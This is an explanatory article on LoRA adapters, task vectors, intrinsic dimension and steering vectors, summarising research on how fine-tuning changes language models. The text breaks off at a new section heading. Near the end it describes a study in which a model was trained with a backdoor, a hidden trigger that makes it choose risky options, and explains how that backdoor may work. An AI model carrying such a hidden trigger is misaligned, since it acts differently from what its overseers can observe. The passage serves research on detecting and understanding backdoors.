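# LoRA adapters and task vectors as learned directions of model behaviour

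## Weights, activations and what a direction is

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. Developers use it to make a language model better at a task, such as summarising, or to change a trait, such as how readily it refuses requests. A task vector is the network's weights (the numbers it computes with) after fine-tuning minus its weights before. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a compact form of such a difference, trained as a small separate part while the original weights stay frozen. Researchers can scale either one up or down, remove it or combine it with others, and the model's behaviour often changes accordingly.

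Two recurring questions are how a small change to the weights can change behaviour so much, and what the success of that change shows about where a capability is stored. If subtracting a vector makes a model less toxic, it may well be wrong to conclude that the toxicity was in the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Nobody chose where the capability would be stored, so researchers have to infer its location.

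### A transformer layer as matrices

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which each layer then changes. These numbers, called activations, depend on the input, while the weights stay the same for every input.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running list at each token as a "residual stream". A layer has two parts: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small network that works on each token separately. Each block multiplies the stream by one or more matrices to get its input, computes something, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds the product back into the stream. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the original token's numbers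 and everything that earlier layers have added. It does no processing of its own. Its width runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. (The picture sets aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block.)

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced the adapter in *LoRA*, count four weight matrices in a layer's attention block and two in its MLP block. Fine-tuning changes the entries of such matrices, turning a matrix W0 into W0 + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update. For an input x, the output changes from W0x to W0x + ΔWx, so the update adds a second term to the old output. This separation holds for one matrix and a fixed input. In later layers, x itself has changed because the earlier layers have changed too, and the non-linear steps between matrices mix the old and new terms.

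### Length, angle, rank

A vector is a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow. For example, (3, 4) is an arrow that goes three steps right and four up. Its norm is its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the vector by its norm gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8). The longer vector (6, 8) has the same direction.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their norms. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) that gives (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. The value is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), −1 for (3, 4) and (−3, −4), and 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles. A cosine of 0.5 is unremarkable for two random arrows on a sheet of paper, but it is high for vectors in large models, which have many more dimensions. In a thousand dimensions, the cosine of two random vectors is typically within a few hundredths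 of zero.

A matrix turns one vector into another. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) sends (1, 0) to (2, 1), (0, 1) to (4, 2), and (2, −1) to zero. Every output is a multiple of (2, 1). For an input (x₁, x₂), the multiplier is x₁ + 2x₂, which measures how much of the pattern (1, 2) the input contains. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its outputs. This matrix has rank 1, with input direction (1, 2) and output direction (2, 1). In three dimensions, the matrix that sends (x, y, z) to (x, y, 0) has rank 2 because its outputs fill a plane.

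Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called the singular value. The input directions of different pieces are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1, and its singular vectors lie along the two diagonals. Dropping the weaker piece leaves the closest rank-1 matrix to the original, which has 1.5 in every entry. This matrix still sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) but sends (1, −1) to zero. Weight matrices in language models can have thousands of singular values. People often call such a matrix "low-rank" when a few large values account for most of it, even if the rest are not exactly zero.

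### Two spaces

If all of a model's weights are written as one long vector θ, the model is a single point in weight space. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that space has 175 billion dimensions. Fine-tuning moves the point from its starting position θ0 to a new one, and the vector from the old position to the new one is the task vector, τ. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) introduced the term and describes the task vector as a direction in weight space along which moving improves performance on the task.

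Activation space has far fewer dimensions than weight space. In GPT-3 it has 12,288 at each layer. Each token adds a point at every layer, so a text of a thousand tokens produces a thousand points per layer, while the weights stay at the single point θ. In either space, a behavioural direction is one along which movement changes a measured behaviour.

The standard tool in activation space is the steering vector, a vector added to the activations while the model runs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues built steering vectors from two-option questions. For a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), they ran the model on each question twice, once ending in the letter of the sycophantic answer and once in the letter of the other. They recorded the residual stream at that letter, subtracted the second recording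 from the first, and averaged the differences over many questions so that most differences unrelated to the trait would cancel. They then added a multiple of this average at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea with a multiplier of 2 and discussed sugar and fat with a multiplier of −2.

The effect varied by trait. On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept changes from its developers), the 13-billion-parameter chat model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83 at multipliers of −1, 0 and 1. For sycophancy the figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector did not increase sycophancy. Larger multipliers reduced the quality of the model's text.

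Steering adds the same vector at every token, whereas the addition ΔWx depends on x and can be zero. The 2026 paper *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* points out that the weights therefore cannot absorb a constant offset. (A bias term could, where the architecture has one.) Removing a direction found in activation space, by contrast, is a linear operation. If d is that direction scaled to length 1, replacing W with W − ddᵀW builds the removal permanently into the matrix. For example, if the original output is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the new output is (0, 4). The change, −ddᵀW, only adds output along d, so it is a rank-1 weight update.

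As *Steer2Edit* (2026) notes, the output of a matrix that writes to the residual stream lies in the same space as a steering vector, so the two can be compared by taking the cosine between them. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) took a single training step on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and measured the average shift in its activations. The shift had a cosine of about 0.58 with a steering vector that they had separately built from true and false statements. This is far above chance, but still some way below the cosine of 1 that identical directions would have. They call the result preliminary because it varied between layers.

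### The other task vector

The term "task vector" can also refer to a vector of activations. In in-context learning, a language model picks up a rule from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", for instance, it will tend to answer "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) asked in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* whether the model condenses the examples into one vector. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query ("Plum") and copied the activation at the last arrow from an intermediate layer. Then they ran it on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the activation at the arrow with the copy.

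Across 18 simple tasks and several open models, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy that the model had with the examples in view; the bare query reached only 10–20%. The copied vector could also override examples of another task. With a prompt full of next-letter examples (a → b) and a vector from the capital-letter task (a → A), the model gave the capital 77% of the time. The tasks had one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues leave open how harder ones work. Later, *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found such vectors in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic problems, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector acts much like a single representative example.

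Hendel and colleagues deliberately borrowed the name "task vector" from Ilharco and colleagues because they considered the motivation similar, but the two objects have little else in common. An in-context task vector, as in Hendel's work, is an activation with a few thousand entries, produced by a prompt. Ilharco's task vector comes from training and has one entry for every weight in the model. From here on, "task vector" without a qualifier means Ilharco's.

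### How few dimensions training needs

Work on the intrinsic dimension of learning problems gave an early reason to expect that small changes might be enough. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) starts with the toy problem of choosing 1,000 numbers so that the first hundred sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on through ten groups. The ten sums are the only constraints, so from any solution one can move in 990 independent directions and still have a solution, which leaves an intrinsic dimension of 10.

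Nobody can count the constraints in a real network this way, so Li and colleagues measured them indirectly. They drew a random starting point θ0 and a random matrix P with d columns, froze both, and trained only a short vector z of d numbers:

θ = θ0 + Pz

They then raised d until the network reached 90% of its ordinary performance. A classifier of handwritten digits with 199,210 weights reached that level at a d of about 750. When they varied the size of the network by a factor of 24, the required d changed by a factor of only 1.33.

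*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) has since defined the intrinsic dimension exactly, as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. Suppose the solutions form a straight line in three-dimensional space. A random line will almost surely miss it, but a random flat plane will almost surely hit it, so the intrinsic dimension is 2. If the solutions fill a flat plane, a random line is enough, and the intrinsic dimension is 1. The search needs fewer dimensions when the solutions are more redundant. Strictly applied, the definition gives any bounded set of solutions the full dimension of the space, because a random plane of lower dimension always has some chance of missing it. Practical measurements therefore need some tolerance, which the 90% threshold provides.

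Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the procedure to fine-tuning, with a pre-trained language model as θ0 instead of a random start. For each dataset, they first fine-tuned all the weights to get a target score. They then trained z alone at many values of d between 10 and 10,000, and took the smallest d that reached 90% of the target. Storing a full random P for a d of 1,000 would have needed 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random matrix that a computer can apply without storing it. In the version that did best, a few of the d numbers set how strongly each layer changed.

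| Model | Paraphrase detection (MRPC, about 3,700 examples) | Duplicate questions (QQP, about 363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has 355 million weights, but training only 207 numbers gave it most of the performance of full fine-tuning on the first task. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pre-trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and found that the required d fell steadily as pre-training went on, although pre-training did not include the test tasks. Larger existing models also tended to need a smaller d. They interpret this as pre-training compressing later tasks, so that less has to be specified when the starting model is better.

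The 90% threshold makes these figures look somewhat more impressive than they are. In the paper's example, full fine-tuning scores 85%, so the threshold is 76.5%. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing scores 50%, so reaching the threshold means recovering only 26.5 of the 35 points above chance, or about three quarters. However, a random subspace is a crude way to search, and the true dimension is probably even lower, according to the paper. The random matrix spreads each of the 207 trained numbers over the whole model, so they don't correspond to 207 places in the network.

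The useful subspace can also change during training. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko made a small transformer forget one task by overtraining it on another, then retrained it briefly until the task came back, and checked which low-dimensional subspaces contained the recovery. The subspace that had mattered for the task before the forgetting contained almost none of the recovery, and the useful subspace drifted substantially within 100 steps. With LoRA adapters on two small GPT-2 models, the first few recovery updates spanned a subspace that contained 77% of the whole movement. A few dimensions were enough at any moment, but those dimensions changed during training. The evidence for low rank was weaker on billion-parameter models, where low rank was hard to separate from sampling noise.

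Hu and colleagues cite the 2018 and 2020 papers as the inspiration for LoRA. They hypothesized that if fine-tuning needs few dimensions, the update ΔW to each matrix might also have low rank. These are different properties. Moving along one random direction in weight space involves training a single number, but it normally changes every matrix by an update of full rank. A rank-1 update to a 12,288-by-12,288 matrix has more than 24,000 numbers to train. Low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't guarantee that a low-rank update will be enough, so the hypothesis had to be tested by training with one.

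## How a LoRA adapter is built and trained

A LoRA adapter limits the update to a chosen rank, r. For a weight matrix W0 with d rows and k columns, Hu and colleagues freeze W0 and train two thin matrices beside it: A, with r rows and k columns, and B, with d rows and r columns. For an input x, the output becomes

h = W0x + (α/r)BAx

where α is a constant that the developer picks. The rows of A are input directions, and the columns of B are output directions. Ax contains one number for each row of A, and B multiplies each number by the matching column and adds up the results. For example, the rank-1 matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) splits into A = (1, 2) and B = (2, 1), written as a column. The input (3, 1) then gives Ax = 5 and BAx = (10, 5).

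### The first steps of training

At the start, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros. BA is therefore zero, and the model behaves exactly like the base model.

Training changes each number according to its gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as that number changes. Let g be the gradient for the output h, and set α/r to 1. The gradient for B is g(Ax)ᵀ, and the gradient for A is (Bᵀg)xᵀ. B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is also zero and the first step changes only B.

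Suppose g is (−1, 0), so the error would fall if the first output rose. With the A and x above, the gradient for B is (−5, 0). A plain gradient step with a learning rate (step size) of 0.01 moves B from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0). On the second step, if g is still the same, the gradient for A is (−0.15, −0.05), so A starts to move, but much more slowly than B. Neither matrix would train if both started at zero, because both gradients would stay at zero. If both started at random values, the adapter would alter the model before any training.

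Most developers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that A's entries soon move about as fast as B's. Even so, changes to A have little effect while B is small. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 research post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the result as an effective learning rate that rises during training. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) show mathematically that as width and rank grow, changes to A contribute a vanishing share of what the adapter learns. A then acts almost like a fixed random filter, and the adapter learns almost entirely through changes to B.

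This makes it risky to read a row of A as a pattern that the task required, because some of the row may be left over from the random start. The whole row probably isn't, though. When Hu and colleagues trained two rank-64 adapters for GPT-3 from different random starts, the two A matrices shared some of their strongest directions, whereas two random matrices shared none. This is compatible with the result from Chen and colleagues, who analyse a fixed number of steps with a single trainable layer and a single training example.

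### What α does

Hu and colleagues divide BA by r so that they don't have to retune everything when they change the rank. According to Thinking Machines, this works because BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, each with the same expected first update. Dividing the sum by r turns it into an average, whose expected size doesn't depend on r. In the company's runs, the early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers worried a bug was making the code ignore the rank.

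α also overlaps with the learning rate. With Adam, multiplying α by 4 while halving both learning rates and the starting scale of A leaves the training essentially unchanged. Hu and colleagues therefore set α to the first rank they tried and left it there.

Another convention sets α to 2r, so the multiplier is 2 at every rank. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found this crucial at high ranks. A rank-256 adapter trained on code did much better with an α of 512 than with 256 or 32 at every learning rate tested. Raising the learning rate to make up for a small α tended to make training unstable. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that dividing by r leaves only a narrow range of stable learning rates. However, Thinking Machines kept α at 32 and could not improve on it, so the best convention is still unsettled.

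With a constant multiplier, the learning rate has to fall as the rank rises. Chen and colleagues derive that it should be inversely proportional to the square root of the rank. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), a comparison of optimisers that used α = 2r, provides data for a rough check. From rank 2 to rank 512, a 256-fold increase, the best learning rate should fall by a factor of 16. With Adam on a set of maths problems, it fell by a factor of about 14, from 0.001 to 0.00007. However, 0.001 was the highest rate tested, so the best rate at rank 2 may have been higher. On a code dataset, the best rate fell only tenfold.

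### Merging and cost

After training, a developer can compute W0 + (α/r)BA once and store the result in place of W0. It has the same shape as W0, so the merged model runs as fast as the base model. Some earlier adapters added layers that had to run in sequence, which slowed GPT-2 Medium by 20–30% on single short inputs in tests by Hu and colleagues. Subtracting (α/r)BA restores W0, apart from rounding errors. The developer can then switch tasks by adding another adapter's (α/r)BA.

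A merged model can serve only one adapter at a time. A server that handles requests for many adapters can instead keep one copy of the base model and compute each adapter's low-rank product separately, which is somewhat slower.

During training, LoRA mostly saves memory. Adam keeps running averages for every number it trains, and LoRA avoids storing these for the frozen weights. For GPT-3, this reduced the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. LoRA saves less computation. For an N-by-N matrix, full fine-tuning takes N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers and N² to compute the gradient for the matrix. A LoRA adapter of rank r skips the last N² and adds 6Nr, which brings the total to slightly more than two thirds that of full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA sped up training on GPT-3, but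 Biderman and colleagues found that it tended to be slower than full fine-tuning with standard software and a fixed batch size.

### An adapter for GPT-3

Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and in most runs only the query and value matrices. (The query matrix helps to determine which earlier tokens a token reads from, and the value matrix helps to determine what it copies from them.) GPT-3 has 96 layers, which makes 192 such matrices, each 12,288 by 12,288. At rank 4, A and B each have 4 × 12,288 entries, so the total is

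2 × 192 × 12,288 × 4 = 18,874,368

or about 18.9 million numbers. The whole model has over 9,000 times as many. The adapter takes up roughly 35 megabytes, and the model 350 gigabytes. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need 35 terabytes, but one base model with a hundred adapters needs about 354 gigabytes.

Hu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three tasks: turning questions into database queries (WikiSQL), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and summarising chats (SAMSum, scored by word overlap with a human summary).

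| Method | Numbers trained | WikiSQL | MNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

Results on WikiSQL varied by about 0.5 points between runs, so the three methods performed about equally there. LoRA was clearly ahead on the other two datasets. However, training only the model's bias terms (constants added to the outputs of matrices) also beat full fine-tuning on MNLI, scoring 91.0. The full fine-tuning run may have fallen short of what that method can achieve, in which case the table somewhat overstates LoRA's advantage.

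The effect of rank was even more surprising:

| Task and matrices adapted | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL, query only | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| WikiSQL, query and value | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| WikiSQL, all four attention matrices | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| MNLI, query and value | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.4 |

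On WikiSQL, raising the rank of the query and value updates from 1 to 64 improved the score by 0.1 points, well within random variation. Hu and colleagues also compared the input directions of a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter. The strongest direction overlapped substantially between the two, but most of the others did not, and the researchers suspect that the others are mostly noise. On GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, the error on held-out data fell up to rank 16 but no further, even at rank 1,024.

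"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" says in a footnote that low ranks should not be expected to work everywhere. It gives the example of a new task in a different language from the one used in pre-training, where retraining the whole model could certainly do better than LoRA with a small r. The three GPT-3 tasks were all in English, apart from the database queries, and were easy by later standards.

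### What an adapter can express

If r is as large as the matrix allows, BA can equal any update. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Zeng and Lee that an adapter with a rank of half the model's width can turn one transformer into any other of the same size.

The required rank can be halved because some matrices in a transformer are applied in pairs, one after the other, so their updates can split a change between them. Suppose both matrices in a pair initially leave a two-number input unchanged, and the target is to multiply the first number by 3 and the second by 5. Making the whole change in one matrix takes a rank-2 update. If one matrix triples the first number and the other multiplies the second by 5, each needs only a rank-1 update.

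The theorem explains little of LoRA's success. Its rank of half the model's width is 6,144 for GPT-3. At that rank, A and B together have as many entries as the square matrix they adapt, so LoRA doesn't reduce the number of trained parameters. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable adapter exists, not that training will find it. If rank 1 is enough on WikiSQL, the base model must already be close to a model that does the task well, or at least close in the ways that matter.

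### When capacity binds

Biderman and colleagues chose harder tasks, code and mathematics. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on each through continued pre-training on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and through instruction fine-tuning on roughly 70–100 million tokens of questions with answers. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and tested adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the attention and MLP matrices. The table gives the best scores at rank 256 on short programming problems for code and grade-school word problems (GSM8K) for mathematics.

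| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pre-training | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Code, instructions | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics, continued pre-training | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 63.4% | 64.2% |

In continued pre-training on code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to get about as far as full fine-tuning got with 4 billion. Rank mattered a great deal in training on code instructions, where scores after four passes through the data were 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. In mathematics, rank 64 was nearly enough, perhaps because word problems in English are closer than code to what the model had already seen.

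Full fine-tuning changed the models in many directions. After continued pre-training on code, about 2,000 singular values were needed to account for 90% of the update to one attention matrix of width 4,096. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning naturally produces low-rank updates. The task may still need fewer directions, since adding faint random noise to a matrix gives a similar spread of singular values. Biderman and colleagues accept that a good low-rank solution may exist even though full fine-tuning does not typically find it.

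LoRA also did less damage to other abilities. After training on code instructions, the average score on three tests of common sense and school science was 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64 and 41.4% for full fine-tuning. A model that learns less tends to forget less, but *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well. At large learning rates, LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning.

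Thinking Machines tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, measuring how well the models predicted text. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same error. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve for a while and then improved more slowly, with the lowest ranks slowing first. The company describes this as an adapter running out of capacity, and makes a rough estimate of when it will happen by comparing how much the adapter can store with how much the dataset contains. Earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits of information per weight, and a typical dataset contains at most about 1 bit per token that a model would have to memorise.

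This estimate fits the largest gaps that Biderman and colleagues found between LoRA and full fine-tuning. At rank 256, an adapter on all the matrices of an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 0.7 billion numbers, enough to store about 1.4 billion bits, while 20 billion training tokens could contain 20 billion bits. The estimate does not explain why a rank-64 adapter also fell well short of full fine-tuning on the code instructions. These came to only 73 million tokens, and the adapter should have had room for several times that many bits. Either the estimate is too crude or something other than storage limited the adapter, such as the difficulty of training two matrices through their product. Thinking Machines acknowledge they cannot yet accurately predict where the results of the two methods will diverge.

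### Learning rate and choice of layers

The results of many comparisons between LoRA and other methods depend on the learning rate. Thinking Machines searched for the best rate on 14 models and found that LoRA needed a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did, a ratio they could not explain. Biderman and colleagues give the same rule of thumb. A researcher who uses one rate for both methods will therefore put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

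Even when the ratio between the two learning rates is right, setting both too high can hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the methods on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with learning rates fixed in advance at the usual ratio of ten to one. Over 15 runs each, full fine-tuning averaged 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. Both rates turned out to be four times too high, which lowered validation accuracy by 3.4 points for LoRA but only 0.2 for full fine-tuning, so better tuning might well have removed the whole gap.

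The same problem affects claims about improved versions of LoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed 64 studies and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. They properly tuned ordinary LoRA and nine variants on four kinds of task, using models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. The best scores were all within 1–2% of one another, although gains of 10% or far more had been reported for some of the variants.

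Chen and colleagues offer a way to find the learning rate with less compute. If B starts with random values and A with zeros, and the update is not divided by r, the best learning rate is roughly the same for every rank and for full fine-tuning. A developer can then find the rate with a small adapter and use it to train the whole model.

An adapter's performance also depends on which matrices it modifies. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, partly for simplicity, and many others copied them. Thinking Machines found that this slows learning even on small datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention to the MLP adapter did not improve it further. Biderman and colleagues also found that most of the gains came from the MLP matrices.

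Thinking Machines suggest an explanation based on gradients. In a short training run, a step on one example changes the model's prediction on another in proportion to the dot product of the two examples' gradients (the sum of the products of matching entries). Every trained weight contributes a term to that sum, and most of the weights are in the MLP blocks. An adapter on all layers roughly preserves the sum, so it learns much as full fine-tuning does, whereas an adapter on attention alone leaves out most of the terms.

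### Reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict every token of a text someone supplied. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the answers that earn a high reward more likely. On a maths problem, the reward may be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer of several thousand tokens then provides at most one bit of information about what the trainer wants.

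Thinking Machines calculate this for a training run with about 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each. The rewards contain at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits. In the company's experiments, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on this dataset and on GSM8K. The argument applies to algorithms that learn only from a single reward at the end of each answer, and other kinds of reinforcement learning could absorb more information. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites a similar result for training on human preferences, in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B.

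*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much smaller adapter, TinyLoRA. Even at rank 1, an ordinary adapter needs one number for every entry of an input direction and an output direction. TinyLoRA takes its directions from the strongest singular vectors of each frozen matrix and trains only a few numbers that control how they are recombined. Many matrices can share these numbers. After reinforcement learning with 13 trained numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K, and with 120 it scored 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% at those sizes.

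Morris and colleagues think that supervised training wastes capacity because it treats every token of a solution as equally important, including incidental wording. In reinforcement learning, rewards favour only what makes an answer correct, and other differences between answers tend to cancel out. But the two methods they compared also used text from different sources, since the model learned from its own answers in reinforcement learning and from solutions written by others in supervised training. They note that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

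The size of the gain is uncertain too. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in a table that takes its baseline from earlier work. If 88.2% is right, training 13 numbers added less than 4 points on GSM8K. The gain is clearer on a set of six maths tests, some of them harder, where the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Qwen's pre-training data may also have included similar problems, which is why Thinking Machines used Llama for their main tests.

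*Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the effective rank of adapters, a measure of how many directions carry most of the update, fell steadily during reinforcement learning. During supervised fine-tuning at moderate learning rates, it grew in the models that benefited from the training. The paper used controlled comparisons to trace much of the difference to one step in the reinforcement learning algorithm. The trainer samples several answers to each problem and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, so an answer affects the update only to the extent that its reward differs from the average. This suggests that the low rank depends on how the algorithm uses the rewards as well as on how little information they contain.

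## What an adapter adds to the activations

Whatever method trained it, a finished adapter adds (α/r)BAx to the output of its matrix. With α/r equal to 1, that term is a sum:

BAx = b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x)

Here aᵢ is an input direction and bᵢ is the matching output direction. Each pair is one component of the adapter, and the dot product aᵢ·x sets how much of bᵢ the adapter adds.

Suppose a rank-1 adapter has a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), and W0 is the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. For the input (3, 1), the dot product with a is 3, so the adapter adds 3b = (0, 6) and the output is (3, 7). For (0, 1), the dot product is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. For (−3, 1), the dot product is −3 and the adapter adds (0, −6), which points in the opposite direction to (0, 6).

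If a·x hardly varies, the adapter behaves almost like a fixed steering vector. The inputs (3.1, −2) and (2.9, 5) gain (0, 6.2) and (0, 5.8), so for inputs like these the constant (0, 6) could replace the adapter. Weights can't reproduce a constant offset exactly, but they can come close if the inputs share a feature that a detects. If a·x is large for some inputs and near zero for others, the addition is conditional. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) compares this with conditional steering, in which developers add a steering vector only to the extent that the activations match a chosen concept. In an adapter, the rows of A measure the match and the columns of B supply the steering vectors. Conditional steering can have a threshold, but an ordinary adapter has none, so even a weak match adds a little.

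When an adapter has several components, the addition can vary in direction as well as strength. The addition stays on one line if the dot products stay in fixed proportion to each other, or if the output directions are parallel. A rank-64 adapter can therefore act like a single steering vector, but we have to measure what it adds to know whether it does.

### Adapters that write along one line

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this measurement on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses what it learned in fine-tuning to answer questions of a different kind. In one task, the researchers trained the model on distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and other cities, then asked for the city's real name. In another, they trained it on the inputs and outputs of a function with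 a random name, then asked it to describe the function. In a third, they trained it to always choose the risky option in made-up scenarios, or always the safe one, with no labels on the options, then tested whether it could identify itself as risky or safe.

At the best layer for each task, a rank-64 adapter trained on only the output matrix of that layer's MLP block worked at least as well as adapters on the MLP matrices of every layer. The all-layer adapters almost completely failed the city and function tests, probably because they overfitted to the training data.

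Wang and colleagues then recorded the vector that each one-layer adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Among the 780 pairs of vectors, the absolute value of the cosine was almost always close to 1, so the adapters were using one direction out of a possible 64. This measure doesn't capture the vectors' length or sign, so the strength of the addition could still have depended on the input.

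To test whether a constant vector could replace the adapter, the researchers averaged the recorded vectors and added the result regardless of the input. On the function task, this average matched the adapter in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, which did as well as the adapters or better on the three tasks. The trained vectors were still applied somewhat conditionally, because the researchers chose to add them at the code name in the city and function tasks and at the last token before the answer in the risk task.

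Some of the directions had a readable meaning. Wang and colleagues compared the vector from a safe-choice adapter with the directions the model uses to produce each token. The closest matches included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese and Kannada, along with the unrelated word "clarinet". The researchers found no such meaning in the vectors for the other tasks. On the function task, training with different random seeds produced steering vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. Quite different directions can apparently have the same effect, so a learned vector is not necessarily the model's own direction for the concept.

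In a fourth task, the model had to make risky choices if the prompt contained a trigger and safe choices otherwise, a hidden rule known as a backdoor. This seemed to require an adapter whose effect depended on the prompt. Wang and colleagues left the task out of the cosine comparison. With either an adapter or a steering vector, the model failed the out-of-context test, which asked it to report the backdoor, but it followed the rule with nearly 100% accuracy on new examples like those in training. The steering vector's success is surprising because the researchers added the vector to every prompt, with or without the trigger.

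The researchers think the vector works by changing the last token's attention query so that it matches the trigger. When the trigger is present, the last token attends to it and copies information that pushes the model towards the risky choice. Without the trigger, the query has nothing to match. To test this, they replaced the last token's queries with those of the base model in every layer, and the backdoor stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary. If they are right, conditional behaviour does not prove that the adapter's own effect is conditional, because the adapter can add a constant vector while the base model's attention supplies the condition.

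### What the input directions pick up

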